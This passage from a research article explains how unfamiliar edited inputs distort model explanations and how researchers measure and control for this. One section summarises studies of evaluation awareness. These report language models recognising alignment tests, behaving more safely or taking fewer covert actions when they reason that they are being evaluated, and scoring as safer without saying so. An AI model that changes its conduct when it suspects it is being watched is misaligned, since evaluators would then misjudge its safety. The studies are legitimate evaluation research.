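| Very unfamiliar X-ray | 0 | 1.5 | −2.2 | 0.10 |

The features are about equally large in all three rows, but with these weights φ₂ contributes nothing to the output. Only the bias remains, so the output is the 10% base rate.

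Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. The first was a set of adversarial digits, images with small changes calculated to mislead the network. Although these images were further from the training data, the outputs moved away from the best constant guess, and the features grew instead of shrinking. The second was a model that predicted people's ages from their faces. Its outputs drifted as expected when the researchers blurred the pictures, but the predicted ages rose when they added speckled noise. The researchers suspect the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They do not claim to know in general when the drift will occur.

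### What the direction of the change suggests

In a cue-conflict test, this pattern makes the direction of the change informative. Suppose half of a classifier's training pictures show cats, 30% dogs and 20% elephants. A researcher edits a picture of a dog to give it the skin of an elephant. The table shows two possible results.

| | Cat | Dog | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frequency | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
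| Output for the original dog | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Repainted dog, result A | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Repainted dog, result B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.85 |

Result A suggests a novelty response, since "cat" gained the most although neither cue points to a cat. Result B suggests that the classifier used the skin. The cat with elephant skin described earlier is closer to result B, because most of the probability went to "Indian elephant". Drift towards the base rates would have given each of the classifier's 1,000 labels about 0.1%.

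This sign can mislead in several ways. It doesn't help much with deletions, because removing a cue that the model uses should also move the output towards the base rates. In a yes/no task with equally common labels, an output of 0.5 could mean that the model gave both opposing cues equal weight. If the opposing cue points to the most common label, drift and cue use move the output in the same direction. An edit can also imitate a cue by accident, as the speckled noise seems to have done. A researcher who changed someone's hair colour and left the picture grainy might wrongly conclude that the model uses hair colour to estimate age.

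The best constant guess also depends on what the model was trained to predict. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each of ten labels (1 if right, −4 if wrong) and for abstaining (0). The best constant guess for each label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is lower than the reward of 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, the model abstained more often. It had never trained on noisy pictures, so it could not have learned to abstain in response to noise.

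The evidence for drift comes mainly from image networks, and the only text model tested was a small model related to BERT. The findings may not apply to large language models that write whole answers.

### What an output for a deleted word means

Many methods for explaining a text classifier replace words with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a missing word, and measure how much the model's confidence falls. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain what can go wrong. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, the mask token alone, so every word's importance depends on one number:

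importance of a word = f(word) − f(mask)

The model returns a value for f(mask), but no training example showed what that value should be. That value depends on the model's state before this training, on settings such as the learning rate, and on the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. Suppose two versions of the model both give "awful" a 95% probability of being negative. If one gives the mask token 70% and the other 20%, the importance of "awful" is 25 percentage points in the first and 75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

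Hase and colleagues argue that, for a given trained model, replacing a word does cause the fall in confidence. They reject the common criticism that nobody can tell whether the missing word or the unfamiliar input caused it. If the masked input had been familiar, the model would have had different training data and would have been a different model. They see the problem in how people interpret the result. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and Hase and colleagues call the score "socially misaligned" when it partly reflects the random seed. The token-level effect is correct, but it does not measure what the model learned about the word.

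Hase and colleagues compared five ways of deleting words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tasks, then deleted 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random. Each method deleted the same words, so they took differences in accuracy between methods as a sign of how unfamiliar the edited texts were to the model.

- Using the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the deleted words worked best.
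- Cutting the words out, so that the text became shorter, was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on film reviews.
- Replacing the numbers that represent a word with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on film reviews.
- Filling the gaps with words from a language model, and combining the predictions over several fillings, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

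The last result is surprising, since filled-in text should look more natural than text with gaps. One possible reason is that the new words can be evidence for a different answer. For example, "the film was ___" may be filled with "great" when the original word was "dull". Lower accuracy therefore doesn't always mean that the input was unfamiliar to the model.

To make deletions familiar to the model, they added a copy of each example during training with at least half of its words deleted and the label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, but accuracy on inputs with deleted words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between deletion methods almost disappeared.

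Training models on inputs with deleted words also changed importance scores. On one set of yes/no questions about short passages, the researchers used random search to find the deletions that most reduced the model's confidence. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in models trained with deletions. Some of the difference is probably due to how ordinary models respond to unfamiliar inputs, but the extra training also taught models to answer from only a few words, so they may have depended less on each word.

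### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a new model for each way of removing pixels. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour. A network trained on ordinary pictures scored 76.68% on ordinary pictures and 0.5% on the altered ones. A new network trained on altered pictures scored 63.53% on them. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information, and more than four fifths of the original network's fall in accuracy occurred because it had not trained on such pictures.

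If a model is not retrained after features are removed, even a useless explanation can look good. In a toy data set, only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label. The researchers removed the uninformative features first, the worst possible order, and the original model's accuracy still fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

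Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the model they set out to explain. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the original model very probably used what was removed. If accuracy does not fall, the original model may still have used it. For example, a network might learn to sort red squares from blue triangles by colour alone. If a researcher turns every picture grey and retrains, the new network can learn shape and score 100%. This shows that the task did not require colour, even though the original network used only colour. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the method has a persistent bias in favour of blurry importance maps.

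### Shuffling correlated features

The same trade-off arises with tables of data. Permutation importance, a popular measure, shuffles one column's values across the rows and records how much the model's error rises. If the shuffled column is correlated with another, many of the new rows combine values that never occur together. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

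The effect appears in simulated data where the correct answer is known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights, and the first two of these had a correlation of 0.9. In neural networks and random forests (models that average many decision trees), the correlated pair ranked above the other three equally weighted features, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2 instead of 1. In a linear model, which has the right form for these data, the features ranked correctly.

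A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was correlated with x₁, so the data lay along a diagonal from low values of both to high values of both. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into the empty corners. A tree predicts there by averaging training points from one end of the diagonal or the other, and x₂ can determine which end. The forest's prediction therefore changes with x₂, although x₂ has no effect on the outcome.

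The neural networks failed differently, in that their predictions in the empty corners varied more from one trained network to the next. These small networks had only two inputs, whereas Kang and colleagues limit their claim about drift to inputs with many dimensions, such as images. Drift towards a constant may therefore not occur in every model.

Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, or replacing its values with ones that are plausible given the other features. These methods ranked the features similarly to one another, but they all give correlated features less credit. In a linear model, the score is proportional to

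weight² × the variance of the feature that the other features cannot predict

With a correlation of 0.9, that remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the total, so the feature's score is about a fifth of what it would be if the features were independent. Ordinary shuffling can therefore overstate how much a model uses a correlated feature, while the alternatives can make a heavily used feature look unimportant. In data on bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high with ordinary shuffling and low after retraining. Both rankings could be right if the original forest used temperature but a retrained one could predict well without it.

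*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three alternatives that reduce or eliminate predictions for such impossible combinations.

### Scenarios that look like tests

A large language model can also treat an unusual input as a test. Its training data include discussions of experiments and safety evaluations, so an artificial scenario may be a cue that it is being tested. Its output may then become more cautious, or closer to what an evaluator would want, rather than drifting towards a base rate.

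Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured how often models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company mentioned that they might be in a test. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. Without reasoning, the figures were 26.5% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. Models that mentioned a test did not necessarily believe they were in one, since they often went on to treat the scenario as real.

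The researchers separated two possible causes, the task and the environment. They summarised the tasks in records of real coding work at their institute, then ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. When asked which records came from an evaluation, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated environment was therefore hard to recognise when the task was ordinary. But models could still tell the scenarios with an opportunity for sabotage from real work, often because the stakes were so high. A more realistic environment cannot remove this clue, because the high stakes are part of what the researchers want to test.

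Some methods look for signs of recognition inside the model, but other cues can mislead them. One such method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), an ordinary probe for "evaluation" mostly detected format. It labeled 94.5% of everyday requests as evaluation after the researchers rewrote them in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. When the researchers trained a probe on data in which format and purpose varied separately, that error rate fell to 7.2%.

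Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour seems to depend on the model and the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when open-weight reasoning models stated that they were being tested, this had little causal effect on their benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. The review also describes models trained on documents about how evaluations work. These models scored as safer without mentioning a test, so counting mentions can miss the effect.

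Some of the best evidence comes from editing the model's reasoning instead of the scenario. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes removing passages in which a model reasoned that it was being evaluated. The model then took more covert actions, and it took fewer when such passages were inserted from other transcripts. Neither edit changed the behaviour in every case. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, researchers found that steering models' internal activity towards or away from test awareness significantly affected their safety behaviour, and that the effects differed between models.

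### Adding realistic detail

In a paired edit, both versions of the input usually look equally artificial. If this shifts both outputs by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes the shift, but it doesn't correct for any change the artificial setting makes to how much the edited cue affects the output.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the setting can greatly affect how a model treats candidates of different races. They asked models whether to interview job candidates, changed the names on résumés to signal race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points in four open-weight models. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of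 its culture from its careers page, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included the added company details and required a yes-or-no answer. The gap disappeared when models reasoned before answering, but came back when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Removing the company's language about diversity, a possible cause, left gaps of similar size.

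These results show that a test with simple prompts can miss a bias that appears in more realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether the models recognised the simple prompts as tests. The added text may have weakened the effect of the instruction not to discriminate, or changed how strict the models were. Strictness matters because when a model accepts or rejects almost everyone, acceptance rates can't differ much between groups. In the "top 10%" test, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all the candidates, so the researchers replaced it with an older version.

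*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a later study of hiring in a Japanese setting, found a bias in favour of women in five models. Here too, an instruction to ignore gender did not reduce the bias in any model, but removing the candidates' names almost eliminated it. To find out whether such differences arise because models recognise a test, researchers would have to vary the realism of the prompt and the name separately, and measure recognition in each combination.

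## Measuring whether an edited input is still a familiar one

To judge how much of a change in output could be a response to novelty, a researcher needs to know how unfamiliar the edited input is. This means checking how common the combination of features is, not just each feature separately. Cats are common in photographs and elephant skin is not rare, but almost no photograph shows a cat with elephant skin.

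### Ordinary values in a strange combination

Suppose a researcher measures two cues, such as how rounded an animal's outline is and how furry its surface is. She standardises both so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, where their correlation ρ is 0.95. If each cue's values follow a bell curve, about 13% of training inputs are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on a given cue, so neither 1.5 nor −1.5 is unusual by itself.

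The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x is from the mean μ while taking correlations into account:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each cue and how the cues vary together. For two standardised cues with values a and b, the formula reduces to

distance² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.95, the denominator is 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975.

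- For (1.5, 1.5), distance² = (2.25 − 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975 ≈ 2.31, so the distance is about 1.5.
- For (1.5, −1.5), distance² = (2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975 = 90, so the distance is about 9.5.

The second point, where the cues conflict, is so far from the mean because the two cues almost always have similar values. Their difference has a standard deviation of only √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.32, but at this point they differ by 3. If the cues are jointly normal, about 32% of training inputs are further from the mean than the first point, but fewer than one in ten billion billion are further than the second.

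When the cues always agree, as with the red squares and blue triangles, ρ is 1 and the distance to a red triangle is infinite. For most photographs and texts, researchers cannot describe the relevant cues with a few numbers, so they need other measures.

### Familiar to what, or to whom?

Researchers use words like "realistic" for three different standards. The table shows how each applies to a red triangle given to a network that was trained on red squares and blue triangles and uses only colour.

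| Standard | The input is compared with | Does the red triangle meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the training data | The inputs in the training set | No |
| Familiar to this model | The model's internal responses to its training inputs | Yes, the network responds as it does to a red square |
| Natural to people | What people have seen or think possible | Yes |

The second standard is the most relevant to a novelty response, which arises inside the model.

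The first is hard to apply to models trained on much of the web. Müller and Hein note that some large training sets are not public, so outsiders cannot search them. Even with access, a researcher would have to decide what counts as the same combination. A set of billions of pictures may include paintings, jokes and composites of animals with the wrong skin, and perhaps the test images from published experiments, but it may contain no X-ray with a particular lesion and a particular scanner mark. A practical alternative is to compare edits with the inputs the model will receive in use, such as one hospital's scans, though this addresses a slightly different question.

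### A classifier that looks for edits

One way to measure this is to train a second classifier to tell edited inputs from originals, then test it on new examples. A classifier of this kind recognised Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten film reviews. *DISSECT* (2021) uses a similar one for generated images, partly because the standard realism score relies on a network trained on ordinary photographs and may not suit drawn shapes or synthetic skin images.

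An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of both, would output

probability that x is an edit = p_edit(x) / (p_edit(x) + p_original(x))

where the two terms on the right are how common x is among edits and originals. An output of 0.9 means that x is nine times as common among edits, so the method can score individual items.

The classifier may detect traces that the model under test ignores, such as a change in image compression, and a weak classifier can miss traces that the model uses. A classifier trained on one type of edit may not recognise another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and a third category for everything else, whose training examples were all cups or skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third category, but did badly on hamsters and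 mice.

### Likelihood under a generative model

Some generative models calculate a probability density for any input. A researcher can train one on the original data, without collecting any edits, and treat a low density as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

Unfortunately, such models can give unfamiliar kinds of data a higher likelihood than the kind they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 pictures scored 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other types of model showed the same pattern,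 but a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the house numbers scored well because their pixel values vary less. Lu, Hao and Chen (*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, 2026) tested this by adding slight noise to the house numbers. The variance barely rose, from 0.05023 to 0.05027, and stayed well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Yet their likelihood fell below that of CIFAR-10 pictures, so variance cannot be the whole explanation.

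Another explanation is that a region can have a high density and still contain very little probability. Suppose a model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over an interval of width 1 and the other 1% evenly over an interval of width 0.001. The density is 0.99 in the wide interval and 10 in the narrow one, but only one sample in a hundred comes from the narrow one. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data instead of whether it is high. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) argues that simple images occupy regions like the narrow interval because they can vary in fewer ways. This would explain why models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign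 such high likelihoods. The paper's method accepts an input as familiar only if its likelihood is high and it can vary in many directions under the model.

Lu and colleagues found that many kinds of network assign higher likelihood to simple images, even within CIFAR-10. A Glow model trained on a single complex picture ranked new pictures in much the same order as one trained on the full set, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89. They do not claim to know why. An edit that erases an object or smooths a surface may therefore raise an image's likelihood even if the result looks odd.

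Likelihood seems to cause less trouble with tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared likelihood with 13 other detection methods on 47 data sets. Likelihood had the best average score and rarely failed where most of the others clearly succeeded. They attribute this to tables having fewer features and weaker correlations than images.

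Even a perfect density model can rank a foreign input as more familiar than a training input. In an example from Li and colleagues, the training data have a mean of 0, the foreign data have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The true training density is higher at a foreign value of 0.5 than at a training value of −1. An inaccurate model centred far to the left would rank these two correctly, because its density falls from −1 to 0.5. Deciding which source an input came from requires comparing its densities under both sources, as the edit-detecting classifier does.

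### Distance in a network's feature space

Researchers can also use the internal features of the model under test, which neither of these measures does. They take the features in one of its last layers, average them for each class of training input, and calculate the Mahalanobis distance from the edited input's features to the nearest average. They often leave out the square root, which does not affect the ranking. This method can detect inputs that the model represents unusually.

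This distance cannot detect differences the network never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to tell its familiar pictures from pictures of dogs. It ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random familiar picture only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The distance therefore failed to measure what was in the training data. It may be better at predicting a novelty response, since a network that represents dogs as cats has little in that layer to mark them as unusual. Similarly, if a network represents the cat with elephant skin as an ordinary elephant, the distance will be small.

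The network may also have learned the relevant features along with many irrelevant ones that obscure them. In the same study, keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one foreign data set were often poor for another, so a researcher would need to know what to look for before choosing them.

The length of the feature vector can also distort the distance. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that some models gave small distances to any input with a short feature vector. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so they could pass as familiar. The same might happen to unfamiliar inputs whose vectors shrink as the model's output approaches a constant. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length consistently improved detection of unfamiliar inputs across the 44 models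 they tested.

A model's confidence is a poor substitute for these distances. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, showed pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence.

### Perplexity and acceptability of text

For text, the most common measure is perplexity, which a language model calculates from the probability p of each of the n tokens given the ones before it:

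perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p)

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. *iFlip* (2026) uses GPT-2's perplexity to score the fluency of its edited texts. This detects garbled wording well, but it measures familiarity to GPT-2, which may be quite different from the model under test.

Text with lower perplexity is not always more natural. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human writing had a perplexity of 23.69, while text that Mistral-7B had rewritten to sound human had a perplexity of 9.03. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexity, and a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. A filter that favours low perplexity may therefore select bland edits.

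Perplexity also depends on both how a sentence is written and what it describes. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, report that GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. Likewise, a male midwife's biography may have a higher perplexity than a female midwife's, even if both are equally well written. Comparing an edited text's perplexity with the original's removes much of the effect of length and vocabulary, but not the effect of content, because the edit is supposed to change what the text describes.

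Linguists distinguish probability from acceptability, which *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) defines as how natural a sentence seems to native speakers. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews ways to estimate one from the other. One score corrects for rare words and length:

score = (log P(sentence) − log P(its words separately)) / number of words

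The second term is the log-probability of the words based only on how common each one is. Suppose a six-word sentence has a log-probability of −30 under the model and a second term of −48, for a score of 3. Replacing one word with a rarer synonym might lower both by 4. The score would still be 3, but the perplexity would nearly double, from about 148 to 289.

Lappin reports that corrected scores from an early type of network correlated at 0.53 with human ratings. Scores from models such as BERT, corrected only for length, correlated at 0.70 to 0.74. In a later experiment, the ratings GPT-4o gave when asked directly correlated at 0.89 with people's.

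A good average correlation between a model's probabilities and human judgments may not hold for edited sentences. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, replaced words in ordinary sentences to find cases where two models disagreed. GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a much higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair said they were more likely to encounter the second. For all nine models in the study, which are old by current standards, people also tended to prefer the original sentences to edited versions that the model rated as at least as likely. The risk of such a mismatch is greatest when the editing software searches for text that a model rates highly, because the search can find sentences that the model wrongly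 rates as likely.

### Asking people

In a study in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), people tried to pick out edited images, and guessing would score 50%. Researchers can also ask people to rate realism and minimality separately. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged 91.3% of the edits to research papers plausible but only 79.4% minimal.

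Realism ratings of edited inputs are hard to interpret without ratings of unedited ones. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), edited mammograms often got middling realism scores, but so did real ones. Some of the apparent faults in the edited images may have come from the original scans.

The wording of the question also matters, because a picture can look like a real photograph and still show something that could not exist. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) uses a model to grade edited pictures of impossible things, such as a hand with six fingers, and tells it to judge only the visual quality. *EditReward* (2025) instead combines physical plausibility, technical flaws and aesthetic appeal in a single rating. A skilfully edited picture of a cat with elephant skin might do well on the first scale and worse on the second.

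People can also overlook changes that affect a network, such as tiny adversarial changes to pixels. Automatic scores do not reliably catch these changes either. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) found that the scores behave in unintended ways on such changes, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the scores can miss a meaningless pattern that fools several classifiers at once. People can recognise the outline of a cat in a picture that none of them would take for a photograph, so asking them what an image shows does not test whether it looks natural.

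### Scores for whole sets

Many studies give one realism score to a whole set of edits. The usual choice for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and edited images through a network and compares the means and covariances of the resulting features. With a single feature, it would be

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. Among the edits, 99% have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.87, and the other 1% are split evenly between −5 and 5. Together, the edits also have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the FID is zero, although one edit in a hundred is extremely strange. Averaging the outputs of an edit-detecting classifier has a similar weakness. If the classifier outputs 0.5 for 99% of the edits and 1 for the rest, the average is only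 0.505.

Whole-set scores are more useful with a baseline. *Falcon* (2026) reports a score of 6.72 for edited X-rays on a version of FID, compared with 4.08 between two sets of real X-rays and 32.74 when the researchers blanked out the object. It also measures how abruptly the image changes at the edge of the edited area. Edited images scored 0.061 and real images 0.031, so the edge was a weak point that was not apparent from the overall score. The mammography study also scored the edited patch separately, which helps because a small patch may have little effect on a score for the whole image.

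### Does filtering bias the test?

Researchers often discard edits that look wrong. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks that an image has changed enough inside the intended area and little outside it. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) filters out contradictory rewrites, such as a review that calls the same thing "poor and smooth", and measures how many get past the filter. Researchers could learn little about the intended cue from the failed edits that such filters remove.

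Filtering out unfamiliar edits is risky. Suppose 800 of 1,000 edits pass a filter, and the model's answer flips on 5% of those and on 40% of the 200 that fail. The flip rate is 12% before filtering and 5% after. If the extra flips were responses to clumsy editing, 5% is the better estimate of the cue's effect. But if the rejected edits described unusual but real people, the filter has removed the cases in which the model depends most on the cue.

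In a cue-conflict test, a strict filter can reject the inputs in which the cues conflict most. With the two correlated cues above, rejecting every input with a Mahalanobis distance over 3 would allow conflicts only up to about (0.47, −0.47). The test would then show how the model handles slight conflicts between the cues, but not the large ones it was meant to study.

The bias is most direct when the filter uses the model under test. Suppose a model confidently follows shape on 30 of 100 conflict images and texture on 20, and is unsure about the other 50. Dropping the unsure cases gives a shape preference of 60%, although the model clearly followed shape on only 30% of all the images. A filter based on human ratings or a separate model is less circular, but it can still change which people the results are about, as an editor does when it declines some biographies. If the filter rejects one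 version of a pair, the researcher should drop both and report which kinds of people are missing.

Researchers can reduce these risks by choosing the filter before they see the model's outputs and by also reporting results for the rejected edits. If the flip rate is about the same at every level of familiarity, filtering has made little difference. If it rises as the edits become stranger, the model may be responding to the novelty itself or using the cue more strongly in unusual cases, and researchers cannot determine which from a familiarity score alone.

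## Control edits that are equally disruptive

A researcher can estimate how much an edit's strangeness changed the output by making a second edit to the same original. A familiarity score does not measure this effect. The second edit, called a placebo edit after the dummy treatment in drug trials, leaves the cue under test alone but disturbs the input about as much as the real edit does.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses a patient's message about arm pain as an example. Swapping the patient's gender changes one token out of 58. The placebo edit also changes one token, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache". If such rewordings change a model's advice as often as gender swaps do, the swaps are poor evidence that the model responds to gender in particular.

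### What the subtraction assumes

The reasoning behind a placebo edit is a subtraction:

change under the real edit = cue effect + novelty response to the real edit

change under the placebo edit = novelty response to the placebo edit

The difference between the two changes equals the cue's effect only if both edits produce the same novelty response. The effects must also be additive, so that the cue has the same effect in a strange input as in a familiar one. Placebo-controlled drug trials rely on similar assumptions. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* says these trials assume that patients' expectations are the same in both groups and add to the drug's effect.

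Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, tested whether the effects add. Each of 46 healthy volunteers received four painful injections of salt water into the jaw muscle, two of which contained the painkiller lidocaine. The researchers announced a painkiller before one of the lidocaine injections and one of the others. The table shows how much each combination reduced total pain, compared with salt water alone with no painkiller announced.

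| | Reduction in pain (mm²) |
|---|---|
| Lidocaine, not announced | 4,653 |
| No lidocaine, but painkiller announced | 1,626 |
| Sum of these two effects | 6,279 |
| Lidocaine, announced | 5,455 |

An ordinary trial would estimate the drug's effect as 5,455 − 1,626 = 3,829, which is 18% less than its effect when nobody expected it. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.049). The difference occurred only in the half of the volunteers with larger placebo effects, but this is partly because the placebo effect is used to calculate it.

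There is reason to expect something similar in neural networks, because Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs often shrink a network's internal features, which would also shrink each cue's contribution. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for a familiar input are 6, with the cue contributing 3, and that any disruptive edit halves every contribution. The placebo edit lowers the log-odds to 3. The real edit, which also deletes the cue, lowers them to 1.5. The difference between the two edits gives a cue effect of 1.5, half the true value for the familiar input.

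To test whether the effects add, researchers can apply the same placebo edit to both members of a contrast pair. For example, if swapping a patient's gender has a different effect once both versions have been reworded, the effects do not add. It is harder to test whether the novelty responses are equal, because researchers cannot observe the real edit's novelty response separately from its cue effect. They can compare the familiarity scores of the two edits, or try several kinds of placebo. If very different placebos change the output by similar amounts, an exact match matters less.

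### Gender swaps compared with paraphrases

Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. The smaller model changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase of one sentence, a difference that was not significant. The larger model changed fewer answers, but it changed more after gender swaps (7.4%) than after paraphrases (6.0%, p = 0.038).

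These paraphrases changed about the same share of tokens as the gender swaps did. To check whether this matching was necessary, the researchers paraphrased 100 other medical cases to five different degrees, changing between 5 and 60% of the tokens. They then asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage at home and whether the patient should visit a clinic. As the paraphrases became heavier, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14% for the first question and from 5 to 13% for the second. An edit's effect would therefore look too small beside a much heavier paraphrase and too large beside a much lighter one.

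GPT-5.2 wrote each matched paraphrase, with feedback on how many tokens it had changed. It had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If it failed, the researchers usually kept the closest attempt below the target.

They used this baseline to re-examine MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. The re-analysis ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three yes-or-no treatment questions, two Llama models and five measures of change. The edit produced a significantly larger change than the paraphrases in only 5 tests, at a threshold that about 1 in 240 tests would pass by chance. All 5 involved the smaller model and an edit that added colourful language, such as exclamations and "really".

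Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers per prompt to compare the edits with sampling noise, the variation between runs of the same prompt. The table has six cases for each edit, one for each combination of question and model. A case counts as exceeding the paraphrases if the edit exceeds them on at least one of the five measures.

| Edit | Cases exceeding sampling noise | Of these, cases also exceeding paraphrases |
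|---|---|---|
| Swap gender | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Remove gender | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Add uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Add colourful language | 6 of 6 | 2 |
| Total | 14 of 24 | 2 |

Running the same prompt many times is not a sufficient control, since 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded sampling noise did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. Some of this drop may come from differences between the statistical tests. The comparison with sampling noise used sampled answers and tested for any difference, while the comparison with paraphrases mostly used other measures and was more demanding.

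The choice of placebo also affected the conclusions. In a separate comparison, the placebo was the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment," added at the start of each case. Both style edits often had significantly larger effects than this sentence, but the gender edits still did not. The short sentence was a weak control for the style edits because the number of tokens they changed was typically more than half the number in the original.

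### Positive and negative controls

When a test finds no effect, it may be because the test can't detect one. A positive control checks for this with an edit that should have an effect if the test works. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than they did after paraphrases.

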